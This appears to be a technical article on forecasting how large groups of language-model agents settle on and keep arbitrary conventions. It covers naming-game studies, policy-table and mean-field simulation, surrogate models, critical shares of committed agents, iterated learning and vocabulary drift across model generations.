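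In groups that mix models, agreement may instead reflect which model is least likely to change its answer. *Who Is the Influencer?* ran naming games with models from seven families and found that groups settled on the stronger model's label, even though no label was correct. Laustsen and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models on tasks that did have correct answers, so this result may not hold beyond naming games. Even so, if a mixed group adopts its strongest model's answer, that doesn't prove the answer is better.

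To find out whether agreement is a useful sign of accuracy, the operator needs tasks with known answers, including ones that a single agent usually gets wrong. If the group agrees as quickly and consistently on its wrong answers as on its right ones, the operator needs another way to check the group's work.

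## Predicting a large deployment from small tests

Few operators can afford dozens of live runs with 1,000 agents, so most have to use tests of small groups to predict what a large one will do. Fitting a curve to the small groups' results and extending it is quick but unreliable. A better method is to measure how one agent responds to every possible memory and simulate the large group from those measurements, but this becomes impractical when agents have long memories or many options.

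### Extending a curve

For example, Flint and colleagues simulated groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African". When fitted to the result for ten agents, the copying formula overstates the chance that "African" will win among 100 agents, and the majority-following formula slightly understates it.

Even errors this small matter to an operator who runs many groups. Out of 1,000 groups of 100 agents, about 19 would settle on "White", whereas the majority-following formula predicts 33 and the copying formula predicts none. A straight-line extrapolation is less accurate than either formula. "African" gained 12 percentage points between three agents and ten, and at that rate it would win every run from about 26 agents upwards.

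A single word pair can't show how large the errors would be for other choices.

Sampling error makes the problem worse. Suppose an operator sees "African" win 14 of 20 runs with ten agents. Its true share of wins could be from about 46% to 88%. For 100 agents, the majority-following formula turns that range into 37% to 99.99%, so the operator can't tell which word will win. If "African" won 72% of 1,000 runs, the forecast for 100 agents would still range from 94% to 98%.

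Neither formula can predict a reversal such as the Llama groups' switch from "straight" to "gay". To predict one, the operator needs to know how agents respond once they have some history.

### Simulating a group from one agent's probabilities

Flint and colleagues got their results for large groups by measuring the policy of a single agent in full. The method has four steps:

1. **List every memory.** One exchange between agents with two words can leave four different records, because the agent and its partner each said one of the two. An agent that remembers up to five exchanges can therefore have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories, including the empty one.
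2. **Read the probabilities.** For each memory, the researchers write the prompt that an agent with that history would see. They read the scores the model gives to the two words at the point where its answer begins, ignore all other words, and rescale the two scores into probabilities that add up to one.
3. **Simulate the exchanges.** The program picks two agents at random, looks up their memories in the table and draws a word for each. It then adds the exchange to both memories and drops the oldest exchange if a memory is full.
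4. **Repeat for each group size.** The same table works for every size, so the researchers can run the simulation 1,000 times for each one.

A live run with 1,000 agents and 30 rounds involves 30,000 exchanges and 60,000 answers from the model. The table needs only 1,365 readings, or 2,730 if the operator reads both menu orders, and further runs then need no queries. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that the team simulated groups of up to a million agents. An operator can also change the sampling temperature without querying the model again, because temperature affects only the rescaling of the stored scores in step 2.

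Unlike the formulas, this method can find reversals, because the table includes both an agent's first choice and all its later responses.

The table soon becomes too large for games with more options or longer memories. Doubling the memory to ten exchanges raises the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. With ten options and a memory of five exchanges, there are about ten billion. One alternative is to query the model only the first time a simulated agent reaches a particular memory, and store the answer. Many possible memories may never occur, especially in groups that agree quickly.

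### Calculating what a very large group will do

In a very large group, the chance differences between agents average out. Flint and colleagues can then replace the simulation with one equation for each possible memory:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents that have memory k. The term −x_k covers agents that lose this memory, since every exchange gives an agent a new one. The double sum covers agents that gain it. An agent with memory i meets an agent with memory j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has memory k. One unit of time is one exchange per agent. The calculation starts with all memories empty and follows the shares as they change. It gives the mean-field limit, which is the predictable behaviour of a well-mixed group as its size grows without bound.

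An invented example with a one-exchange memory is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose agents always repeat a word after a match. After a mismatch, an agent that said B and heard A says A next with probability 95%. An agent that said A and heard B says A next with probability 10%. Let s be the share of messages that say A. Once every agent has had an exchange, the equations reduce to

ds/dt = (0.95 + 0.10 − 1) × s(1 − s) = 0.05 × s(1 − s)

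This is positive for every mixture of A and B, so A always gains. A's share takes about 59 exchanges per agent to rise from 50% to 95%.

A fixed point is a state in which the shares no longer change. In the example, full agreement on A and full agreement on B are both fixed points. A fixed point is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance and unstable if the disturbance grows.

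Suppose nearly everyone says A and one agent says B. That agent now remembers saying B and hearing A, so it says B again with probability 5%. Its partner remembers saying A and hearing B, so it says B next with probability 90%. Each stray B therefore leads to an average of 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 more, so B dies out and agreement on A is stable. In a group that agrees on B, a stray A creates the same two memories, which lead to A with probabilities 95% and 10%. Each stray A therefore leads to an average of 1.05 more, so A spreads and agreement on B is unstable.

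For 1,365 memories, the researchers do the same calculation with a matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is the rate at which a small disturbance eventually grows or, if negative, shrinks. The table gives three cases from Flint and colleagues' preprint.

| Model and words | Growth rate near agreement on the first word | Growth rate near agreement on the second word | What can last in a very large group |
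|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "White" and "African" | −0.62 | −0.92 | Agreement on either word |
| Llama, "White" and "African" | 0.43 | −0.45 | Agreement on "African" only |
| Llama, "less" and "more" | 0.21 | 0.17 | Neither agreement, so the group stays mixed |

When both agreements are stable, these rates don't show which one a new group will reach, because the word with the more negative rate doesn't always win. GPT-4o groups in which any two agents can meet choose "she" over "he", although disturbances die out faster around "he" (−0.83) than around "she" (−0.57). To predict which word a group will choose, the operator has to solve the equations from the group's actual starting point.

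The equations also can't show how large a group must be before its outcome is certain, because they leave out chance. The operator still needs the simulation to find that size.

### Checking the forecast

Flint and colleagues checked their simulations against live groups of Phi-4 or Llama agents, so the GPT-4o figures for "White" and "African" have no live check. When they compared the table with live answers for individual memories, they used Phi-4 agents that remembered three exchanges, not the five in the main experiments. The table differed significantly from the live answers for four memories, but both still favoured the same word in each case.

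That comparison could have missed errors that would matter in a large group. With 1,000 live answers per memory, the standard error can be as high as 1.6 percentage points. In the earlier example of majority-following, a head start of only half a point decided most runs with 1,000 agents.

An operator can guard against this by testing the forecast with live agents at an intermediate size. With 50 agents, for example, the majority-following formula predicts that "White" will win about one run in ten, or about six of 60 live runs. The copying formula predicts about one win in 110 runs, so 60 live runs would usually produce none or one. The operator can compare the policy-table simulation with the same live runs. The operator has little reason to trust a forecast for 1,000 agents if it is already wrong for 50.

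### Replacing each agent with a simpler model

For agents with complicated histories, Itkin uses a cheaper method than listing every memory. Itkin asks the model for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions and fits a formula with two to twelve parameters to them. The formula, called a surrogate, then replaces the model in a simulation that runs on a laptop. All the queries to DeepSeek's models, which Itkin used for most of the work, cost a few dollars.

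The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Before fitting anything, Itkin checks whether the result also appears when agents act at random. EconAgent had reproduced Okun's law, the link between unemployment and economic output, with a correlation of −0.918. When households tossed a coin to decide whether to work, the correlation was −0.998. Output in this economy follows almost directly from the number of people working, so the correlation is not evidence of how the model behaves.

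The Phillips curve, a link between unemployment and inflation, passed this check. EconAgent's published correlation between the two was −0.619. Itkin's surrogates, fitted to decisions from a DeepSeek model that reasoned before answering, gave about −0.67 without being fitted to the published figure.

#### When the error shrinks

The simplest surrogate simulation represents the whole population by its average. Its accuracy depends on what the agents see. If they all respond to one shared signal, such as a count of how many agents use each file format, their individual random choices tend to cancel out. The error then falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so a group 100 times larger has a tenth of the error.

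If the agents belong to separate communities that see different signals, adding more agents to each community doesn't remove the differences between communities, so the prediction error levels off. Reducing it further requires more communities, and even then it falls only as one over the square root of their number. An overall average therefore predicts 10,000 agents in five communities little better than 1,000 agents in the same five. Modelling each community separately solves this problem.

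Agents' responses can also cause an error that stays the same however many agents there are. Suppose agents work with probability 50% when they perceive a signal of 0, 90% when they perceive 1, and 95% when they perceive 2. If half of them perceive 0 and the other half 2, the average signal is 1, which would suggest that 90% work, but only 72.5% do. The gap arises because the response levels off instead of rising in a straight line.

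#### The blind tests

Itkin wrote down predictions before testing them. Three were about epidemics on simulated contact networks, and all three held. The others were about formulas fitted to DeepSeek's work and spending decisions. The simulated agents all received the same signal in one condition, misread it independently in another, and shared a misreading with the rest of their community in a third.

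All five predictions held for spending, where the response is close to a straight line, but two of the five failed for work, where the response levels off. The error from independent misreadings should have kept falling as the group grew, but it stayed at 0.018. Increasing the number of communities from 5 to 80 should have cut the community error by a factor of 4, but cut it by a factor of only 1.93.

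Itkin later traced both failures to the shape of the response. A calculation based on that shape gives an error of 0.018 and a reduction of about 2.0, close to the measured values. It also suggests that adding agents stops helping much beyond about 29 for work decisions and about 25,000 for spending. The match is encouraging, but Itkin found the explanation after seeing the results.

Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of answers from models made by five companies. Three predictions held in 12 of the 13: the error shrinks under a shared signal, it levels off when communities see different signals, and modelling the communities separately corrects it. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, the smallest model tested, for which separate modelling helped less than predicted.

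These tests support Itkin's account of when averaging works. But the simulated agents used the fitted formulas, so the tests don't show that a group of live DeepSeek agents would behave the same way. Itkin acknowledges that nobody has yet done the strongest test, which is to fit a surrogate to the models used in a published simulation and reproduce its result. It is also hard to verify when the predictions were made, because Itkin added them to the project's public record together with the results.

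#### Where a surrogate can fail

A small error in the average can still lead to predicting the wrong winner. Itkin shows that an error stays under control if the group tends to shrink differences, but can grow exponentially if the group amplifies them. A majority-following group amplifies differences near a tie. If a lead grows at 0.2 per round, as in the earlier example, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the first round becomes more than 5 points after 20 rounds. A surrogate may therefore predict the typical level of agreement accurately but not the winner of a close contest.

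A surrogate also needs the right network. In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents, news of a party reached 13 agents. In Itkin's surrogate, the news reached an average of 11.4 agents when each had about six acquaintances, but about 7 with four and about 19 with ten. When every informed agent in the surrogate could talk to everyone, the news reached all 25. Itkin didn't have the town's actual network, so the close match depends on choosing a plausible number of acquaintances.

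The rules of the surrounding system can matter as much as the agents. In TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, language-model investors produced extreme price changes more often than a bell curve predicts. Itkin's surrogates reproduced some typical habits of investors, such as following trends, but they produced the extreme price changes only when Itkin increased the effect of each trade on the price. An operator whose agents share a code repository might similarly need to model how the software combines their changes.

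### One large group or many small ones

The number of agents in a deployment doesn't determine its outcome if the agents work in separate groups. The table shows three ways to arrange 1,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African". The first two rows use simulation results from Flint and colleagues, and the third assumes that every later agent follows the document.

| Arrangement | Likely outcome |
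|---|---|
| 100 separate groups of ten | About 72 groups choose "African" and 28 choose "White" |
| One group in which any two agents can meet | All 1,000 agents choose "African" practically every time |
| Ten agents choose first and record the result in a document that the other 990 follow | All 1,000 agents choose the same word, which is "African" 72% of the time |

With separate groups, the number that choose each option is fairly predictable, even though each group's choice is not. In 95% of such deployments, between about 63 and 81 of the 100 groups would choose "African". Two groups picked at random would disagree about 40% of the time. If the choice were between file-naming schemes, many groups would have trouble exchanging files, but a fault in one scheme would affect only some of them. In one connected group, all the agents would use compatible names, but a fault in the scheme they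 chose would affect them all.

Through the shared document, a chance outcome among ten agents can decide what 1,000 agents do. An operator who sees all 1,000 using the same scheme might take this as evidence of a strong bias, although only one group of ten made the choice.

Shared memory can also turn separate groups into one large group. Suppose 100 teams of ten start using a common memory, where every agent records its choices and reads others' recent ones. Any agent can now influence any other, so N rises from 10 to as much as 1,000 even though the company hasn't added any agents, and forecasts based on separate teams no longer apply.

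The way software selects information for agents can have a similar effect. OASIS, a simulated social-media platform, can show all its agents one leaderboard of popular posts or give each community its own feed. In Itkin's surrogate simulations, an overall average predicted the result well with the leaderboard, but with community feeds its error didn't shrink as the number of agents grew.

An operator who wants groups to stay independent has to control what passes between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes some existing controls. Anthropic's system for managed agents limits how many agents can run at once in a session and keeps sub-agents' contexts separate. Tencent Cloud's system clears an agent's memory at the end of each session. The report presents these measures as ways to contain failures,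 but they can also keep one group's accidental convention from reaching others.

Even separate groups have the same biases if they run the same model. A change to that model could therefore shift the odds in all 100 groups at once, and adding more groups wouldn't average out the effect.

### What can invalidate a prediction

Itkin's EconAgent results show that changing the prompt can change a forecast substantially. With plain wording, asking DeepSeek to reason first changed the predicted correlation between unemployment and inflation from −0.43 to −0.73. Without reasoning, describing the same inflation figure in stronger language changed it from −0.43 to +0.04. Flint and colleagues prompted the model as an outside observer, asking what "Player 1" should do. An agent instructed in its own role may respond differently, so its operator needs a new table.

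**A different model.** Under the same reasoning prompt, two models related to the one Itkin mainly used gave correlations of −0.78 and −0.84 instead of −0.67. Flint and colleagues ran the three open models in compressed form, with each weight stored in four bits. An operator who deploys an uncompressed version of the same model can't assume that its small biases are identical to the compressed version's.

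A table for two bare words contains no information about how agents will respond in a richer task, where they see arguments, tool results or the content of a real file. A surrogate can handle such a task only if its formula includes the features that affect agents' decisions. In the EconAgent example, a formula with fewer than four features stayed inaccurate however many decisions Itkin collected.

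Agents with a longer memory can have histories that the original test didn't cover. This may matter less if old exchanges have little effect. When Itkin measured how DeepSeek updated an opinion, only the most recent few interactions noticeably influenced the result. That finding covers one model and one kind of task, so an operator should check how far back an agent's memory affects its choices before shortening that memory in a simulation.

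The bias itself may change with group size if agents can see what everyone has chosen. In their 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues measured how three models responded to lists of 20 to 500 agents' opinions. The same type of curve fitted at every size, but the bias tended to shrink as the list grew, while the tendency to follow the majority stayed the same or rose slightly. Halving a bias of 0.02 would raise the crossover size from about 625 agents to 2,500, by the formula given earlier for this set-up, if the strength of majority-following stayed at 2. A forecast that used the bias measured with 20 agents would then overstate how predictable a large group is.

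A simulation with a full policy table can reveal that the winning choice reverses above the tested sizes, but only if the operator runs it at the relevant sizes. Running it only at the final size would give the right winner for that size, but would not show that a smaller deployment of the same model tends to make the opposite choice.

Casper and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps information between sessions may no longer behave as it did when the operator approved it. A forecast for a group of agents that start with empty memories may therefore not apply after a few weeks of use. The operator would then have to simulate the group starting from its agents' current memories.

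### What official guidance asks for

Official reports increasingly recommend testing groups of agents but give little guidance on how many to test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an independent expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, gathers scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2026), so it doesn't require any tests. The report does find that interactions between agents create additional risks, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

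Casper and colleagues say that organisations deploying agents should test for behaviour that emerges from interactions between agents, even if each agent has passed its own safety tests. They also recommend testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, which could reveal cases where supposedly separate groups influence one another. Their practical guidance on multi-agent stability doesn't specify group sizes.

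The closest thing to a size requirement in the rules they survey comes from TC260, a Chinese standards committee. Its safety framework takes the scale of a deployment into account when classifying an AI system's risk. This could lead to stricter treatment of large deployments, but classifying a system by its scale does not test how its behaviour changes with scale.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, also wants more tests of interacting agents. Its *New Memo*, published in September 2026, calls for tests of how agents behave with other systems, including whether they come into conflict or collude. The foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends that tests in controlled environments cover several interacting agents, not only individual responses. The memo's five areas for action don't include varying the number of agents.

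An earlier Australian report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), recommends testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, combining simulations with data from real use, and comparing the results with suitable baselines. An operator could move from simulation to live groups of 8, 32 and 128 agents. But the operator can also increase exposure without adding agents, for example by giving the same eight agents access to real customers.

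UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has published lessons from a joint exercise in testing individual agents. It recommends examining the steps an agent takes as well as whether it completes its task. For a group, this would mean recording how each option's share changes as well as which option wins.

So none of this guidance appears to require tests at several group sizes. Quadir quotes Andrea Baronchelli, senior author on the study by Flint and colleagues, as saying that testing one size isn't enough and that "you have to sweep the range".

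For simple choices, policy tables make such tests cheap enough to reasonably require. The case for requiring them is weaker for complex tasks, where testing each additional group size may take many expensive live runs and no one has shown that a cheap simulation can replace them. The evidence also comes mainly from naming games. Ariel Flint, the study's first author, sees no reason why group size wouldn't affect collusion, deception or cooperation, but the study didn't measure any of them.

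Whether anyone can run these tests also depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that runs every agent can measure their policies and choose the group sizes to test. In a shared system, it would need information from the other organisations. Casper and colleagues note that commercial secrecy can make joint testing difficult. In an open environment, an operator may not know which models the other agents use or how many there are.

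## Checking whether the agreement lasts

The tests and forecasts so far stop when a group agrees, but deployed agents keep working after that. Some occasionally use a different option by mistake, and new agents replace old ones. Either can move a group from one convention to another, so the group may not keep the option it first agreed on.

### How rare mistakes can change a convention

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied groups of players who tend to switch to whichever strategy is doing better but sometimes change strategy at random. These random changes never stop, so a group eventually leaves any convention it reaches. They therefore looked at how much of its time a group spends on each convention. If two conventions compete and random changes are very rare, the group spends nearly all its time on the risk-dominant one, the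 option whose tipping share is below one half. Peyton Young published a similar theory the same year and called a convention that prevails in this way stochastically stable.

The points game from earlier shows why. When matching on A earns 130 points instead of 100, A's tipping share is about 45%. Suppose each agent makes the best reply to the group's choices in the previous round, except that 5% of the time it picks the other option by mistake. If ten agents all use B, at least five must make a mistake in the same round before A becomes the better reply. If they all use A, at least six must make a mistake in the same round before B becomes the better reply.

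| Group size | Mistakes needed to leave B | Average wait | Mistakes needed to leave A | Average wait | Share of time on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15,700 rounds | 6 | 363,000 rounds | 96% |
| 20 | 10 | 88 million rounds | 11 | 1.9 billion rounds | 95% |
| 40 | 19 | 110 trillion rounds | 22 | 890,000 trillion rounds | 99.99% |

At one round per second, 10 agents would leave B after about four hours on average, 20 agents after nearly three years and 40 agents after 3.5 million years. The wait grows exponentially with group size because a larger group leaves B only when more mistakes happen at once, and each additional mistake required multiplies the wait. In practice, 40 well-mixed agents that start on B will stay there, even though the theory correctly predicts that they would eventually spend 99.99% of their time on A.

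When agents make mistakes less often, the group spends more of its time on the favoured convention, but it also takes longer to leave the other convention if it starts there. If ten agents make mistakes 1% of the time instead of 5%, they spend 99% of their time on A, but they would take about 41 million rounds to leave B if they started on it.

### When the long wait doesn't apply

These figures assume that agents make mistakes equally often under both conventions. If the ten agents had a 10% error rate under A and a 5% error rate under B, the group would use A only about 30% of the time. Unequal rates are realistic for language models, since Ashery and colleagues found that agents stray more often from a weak word than from a strong one.

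The wait can also be much shorter if agents have only a few neighbours. On a ring where each agent responds to the two beside it, A is the better reply if at least one of them uses it. Two adjacent agents that choose A by mistake can therefore start a cluster that spreads around the ring. Among 40 agents with a 5% error rate, such a pair appears about once in ten rounds, whereas the well-mixed group needs 19 mistakes at once.

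When agents copy labels in proportion to how often they hear them, the wait before the group changes its label doesn't grow exponentially with group size either. Suppose a group agrees on one label and each agent says the other by mistake once in 10,000 messages. A group of N agents makes N times as many mistakes per round as a single agent would, but under unbiased copying each mistake has only a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole group. The two effects cancel, so the group changes its label about once every 10,000 rounds, whether it has ten members or 100. A large group therefore keeps an arbitrary convention for a very long time only if something, such as majority-following, brings stray agents back to it.

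### Groups that abandon an agreed word

Ashery and colleagues tested whether real models keep a convention by filling every agent's memory with successful exchanges on one name and letting the group continue. Groups of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents kept whichever name they started with. Llama 3.1 groups that started on M kept it, with minor fluctuations, but those that started on Q switched to M immediately.

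Agreement on Q is unstable in the Llama 3.1 groups, so it could break down without many mistakes happening at once. Passaro and colleagues found the same instability in simulated groups of 10,000 Llama 3.1 agents. Agreement on "short" over "tall" didn't last on any of the four networks they tried. Agreement on "her" over "his" lasted when any agent could meet any other, but not on the three sparser networks.

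Other models besides Llama also behave this way. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested four smaller open models on words for emotions, colours, shapes and letters. Groups based on a DeepSeek model moved from one emotion word to another without any pressure. For some pairs of words, Llama groups couldn't hold an agreement on either word.

An operator can run the same kind of test by starting a group with memories that contain only the agreed option. A quick collapse is clear evidence that the agreement is unstable, but a group that keeps the option might still abandon it in a longer run. Suppose 20 groups each run for 100 rounds and none abandons its agreed option. If the chance of abandoning it is the same in every round, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average wait before a group does so is more than about 670 rounds. The stability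 tests by Ashery and colleagues used three to ten runs per model, so they could easily have missed rare changes.

### How many dissenters a convention can withstand

Researchers also measure a convention's strength by adding committed agents, which always say the rival word. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the rest of the group switch to that word. In experiments with people, it was about 25%.

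Ashery and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn an agreement ranged from 2% to 67%. One committed agent among 48 was enough to overturn Llama 3's agreement on Q, the weak name. Overturning agreement on M, the strong name, took ten out of 24 agents for Llama 3.1 and 16 out of 24, a majority, for Llama 2.

These numbers are too rough to rank the models closely. Most come from ten runs, and the Llama 3 figures from only three. The Llama 3 groups were also twice as large as the others, and their agents remembered three exchanges instead of five. For the other models, a change counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller share might have succeeded with more time.

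Passaro and colleagues measured critical shares more precisely, using 200 simulated runs of up to 100,000 rounds for each share they tested. They defined the critical share as the smallest at which half the runs changed to the committed agents' word. The table gives the median over word pairs for groups of 10,000 in which any agent could meet any other. It excludes agreements that collapsed by themselves.

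| Model | Share needed to overturn the strong word | Share needed to overturn the weak word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 24% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% |
| Qwen | 44% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% |

The strong word, which is the one that usually wins when a group starts from nothing, was harder to overturn in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. It was easier to overturn in six, and the two words were equally hard to overturn in the other four. Which word usually wins is therefore a useful but not reliable guide to which will last.

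A network can make a convention easier or harder to overturn. When each agent had only four links and the committed agents were placed at random, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the strong word fell from 29% to 13% for Phi-4 but rose from 24% to 31% for Llama. A test in a well-mixed group could therefore overstate how robust a deployed group of Phi-4 agents is, and understate it for Llama.

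How firmly a group holds a word also depends on the alternative. The group may resist switching to one word but switch easily to another, so no single number describes how firm the agreement is. In *Indirect tipping*, 3% of a DeepSeek group could move the group from one emotion word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. For a different pair of words, the figures were 21% and 29%.

The critical share also changes with group size. The same study found that in small groups it can vary a lot between runs, because chance has a large effect on who meets whom and what they say. As groups grow, it may rise or fall before settling at a stable value, so this test also needs repeating at several sizes.

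### When new agents replace old ones

Replacing agents can have the same effect as mistakes. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of being replaced in any round, and the replacement has an empty memory and picks one of the two options at random. Half of the replacements will pick the option that the group doesn't use, which gives the same 5% error rate as in the waiting-time table. If all the agents are replaced at once and nothing carries over, the new group starts over with the same odds as the original.

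Often something does carry over. For example, a coding agent that runs out of space in its context may leave notes for a new copy of the same model. Researchers who study the evolution of language call a series of such handovers iterated learning, because each learner learns from the previous one's output.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up. Their learners start with a prior, a probability for each possible language before they have heard anything. They then use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with what they hear into new probabilities, called the posterior. The prior covers everything that makes one language easier to adopt than another, including memory limits and experience from other tasks, so it need not be innate.

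The result depends on how learners choose a language from the posterior. If they pick each language with its posterior probability, the chain converges to the prior. For example, if the prior gives language A a probability of 60%, learners will eventually use A 60% of the time, whatever the first learner used. The amount of data each learner hears affects only how long this takes.

The proof relies on the fact that if the teachers' languages already follow the prior, learners hear exactly the mix of data their prior predicts. Averaged over that mix, their posteriors equal the prior, so the next generation has the same distribution as the last. To converge to this distribution, the chain must also be able to get from any language to any other eventually. It couldn't do so if every learner copied its teacher perfectly, because the first language would then last forever.

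If learners instead choose the most probable language, a weak bias can become a strong regularity. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths studied this in 2007, looking at how the learners' prior and the limited data passed between generations shape the resulting languages. Students read their paper for the University of Edinburgh's *Simulating Language 2015, lecture 13 pre-reading* (2015).

The effect can be large. Suppose, for example, that an agent that uses A says A in 90% of its messages and B in the rest, and an agent that uses B does the reverse. Each new agent hears one or two messages from its predecessor, then settles on A or B.

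| Prior preference for A | Learners sample | Learners choose the most probable, one message | Learners choose the most probable, two messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | A is used 50.5% of the time | 50% | 95% |
| 60% | A is used 60% of the time | 50% | 95% |

With one message, the evidence outweighs the prior, so the learner adopts whatever it hears and the bias has no effect. With two messages, the learner may hear one A and one B, which cancel out, so even the slightest preference for A makes the learner adopt A. A successor to an agent that uses B adopts A 19% of the time, while a successor to an agent that uses A adopts B 1% of the time. In the long run, A's share is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.01), or 95%.

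A weak bias can decide the outcome without a large group. The chain has only one agent at a time, but the bias acts again at every handover, much as it does in every round of a long game. The 50.5% preference has the same effect as the 60% one because the preference only breaks ties.

A language model at a temperature of zero resembles a learner that chooses the most probable option. At higher temperatures it is closer to a learner that samples from the options, but its probabilities don't necessarily follow Bayes' rule. A chain's outcome can also fail to match the prior when a learner hears from several teachers but assumes they all use the same language. An empty-memory test therefore can't establish what a chain of real agents will settle on.

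An operator can avoid these assumptions by measuring handovers. The formula Griffiths and Kalish give for two languages uses only two numbers: the share of handovers from A that end in B, and the share of handovers from B that end in A. If these are 2% and 1%, A's long-run share is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or one third. The influence of the starting option shrinks at each handover by the sum of the two rates, 3%, so it halves after about 23 handovers. The formula works for any learner that depends only on its immediate predecessor.

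### When published text trains the next model

Agents' choices can also reach later models through published text. Riis studies this process with very simple models that count which words follow which. Each model learns from a body of text and generates new text, which replaces some or all of the old. The next model learns from the result.

In the simplest version, the model draws each word independently, in proportion to how often it appears. If all the text is replaced each time, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process. A word's chance of eventually taking over therefore equals its starting share, as in the neutral Moran process. Riis proves that replacing only part of the text slows drift but doesn't change these odds. If a random quarter is replaced each time, drift is about 2.3 times slower than with full replacement.

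Rare words are the most likely to vanish. A word that appears only once has about a 37% chance of disappearing in a single full replacement. Once gone, it can't return, because these models give zero probability to anything they haven't seen. The Bayesian learners' prior, by contrast, can bring back a language that nobody has used for generations.

Riis also simulated the loop on texts by Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using models that predict each word from the previous two. After the loop had replaced the whole text twelve times, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary remained, but only about 17% to 21% of the three-word sequences. When the loop replaced a quarter of the text each time, at least 82% of the vocabulary remained. Drift removed some unusual spellings that Riis had added to Austen's text, but it also removed rare legitimate words.

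Selection occurs when something filters what gets published. Riis considers agents that look several words ahead before choosing the next one. If they publish text that only reflects existing patterns, the text loses any structure that extends beyond the models' short context, and looking ahead no longer helps. If publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty, deeper structure can survive. Riis proves this for rules that favour text more the better it is and set a standard that short-context models can't meet alone. The proof doesn't cover every strict pass-or-fail filter.

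Such a filter wouldn't necessarily protect a convention. Two file-naming schemes can work equally well, so a test of whether code runs correctly wouldn't favor either one, and their shares of the training text would drift by chance. If each scheme appears thousands of times in that text, drift alone would typically take thousands of generations of models to eliminate one. A scheme that appears only a few times could vanish much sooner.

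Riis acknowledges that modern language models don't follow these simple counting rules, and that real training data is also ranked and curated. A more general result is that a model trained to predict the next word learns the probabilities in the published text, as closely as its design and training allow. If agents publish enough work that uses one scheme, a later model may start with an individual bias towards it, even if the agents first settled on it by chance.
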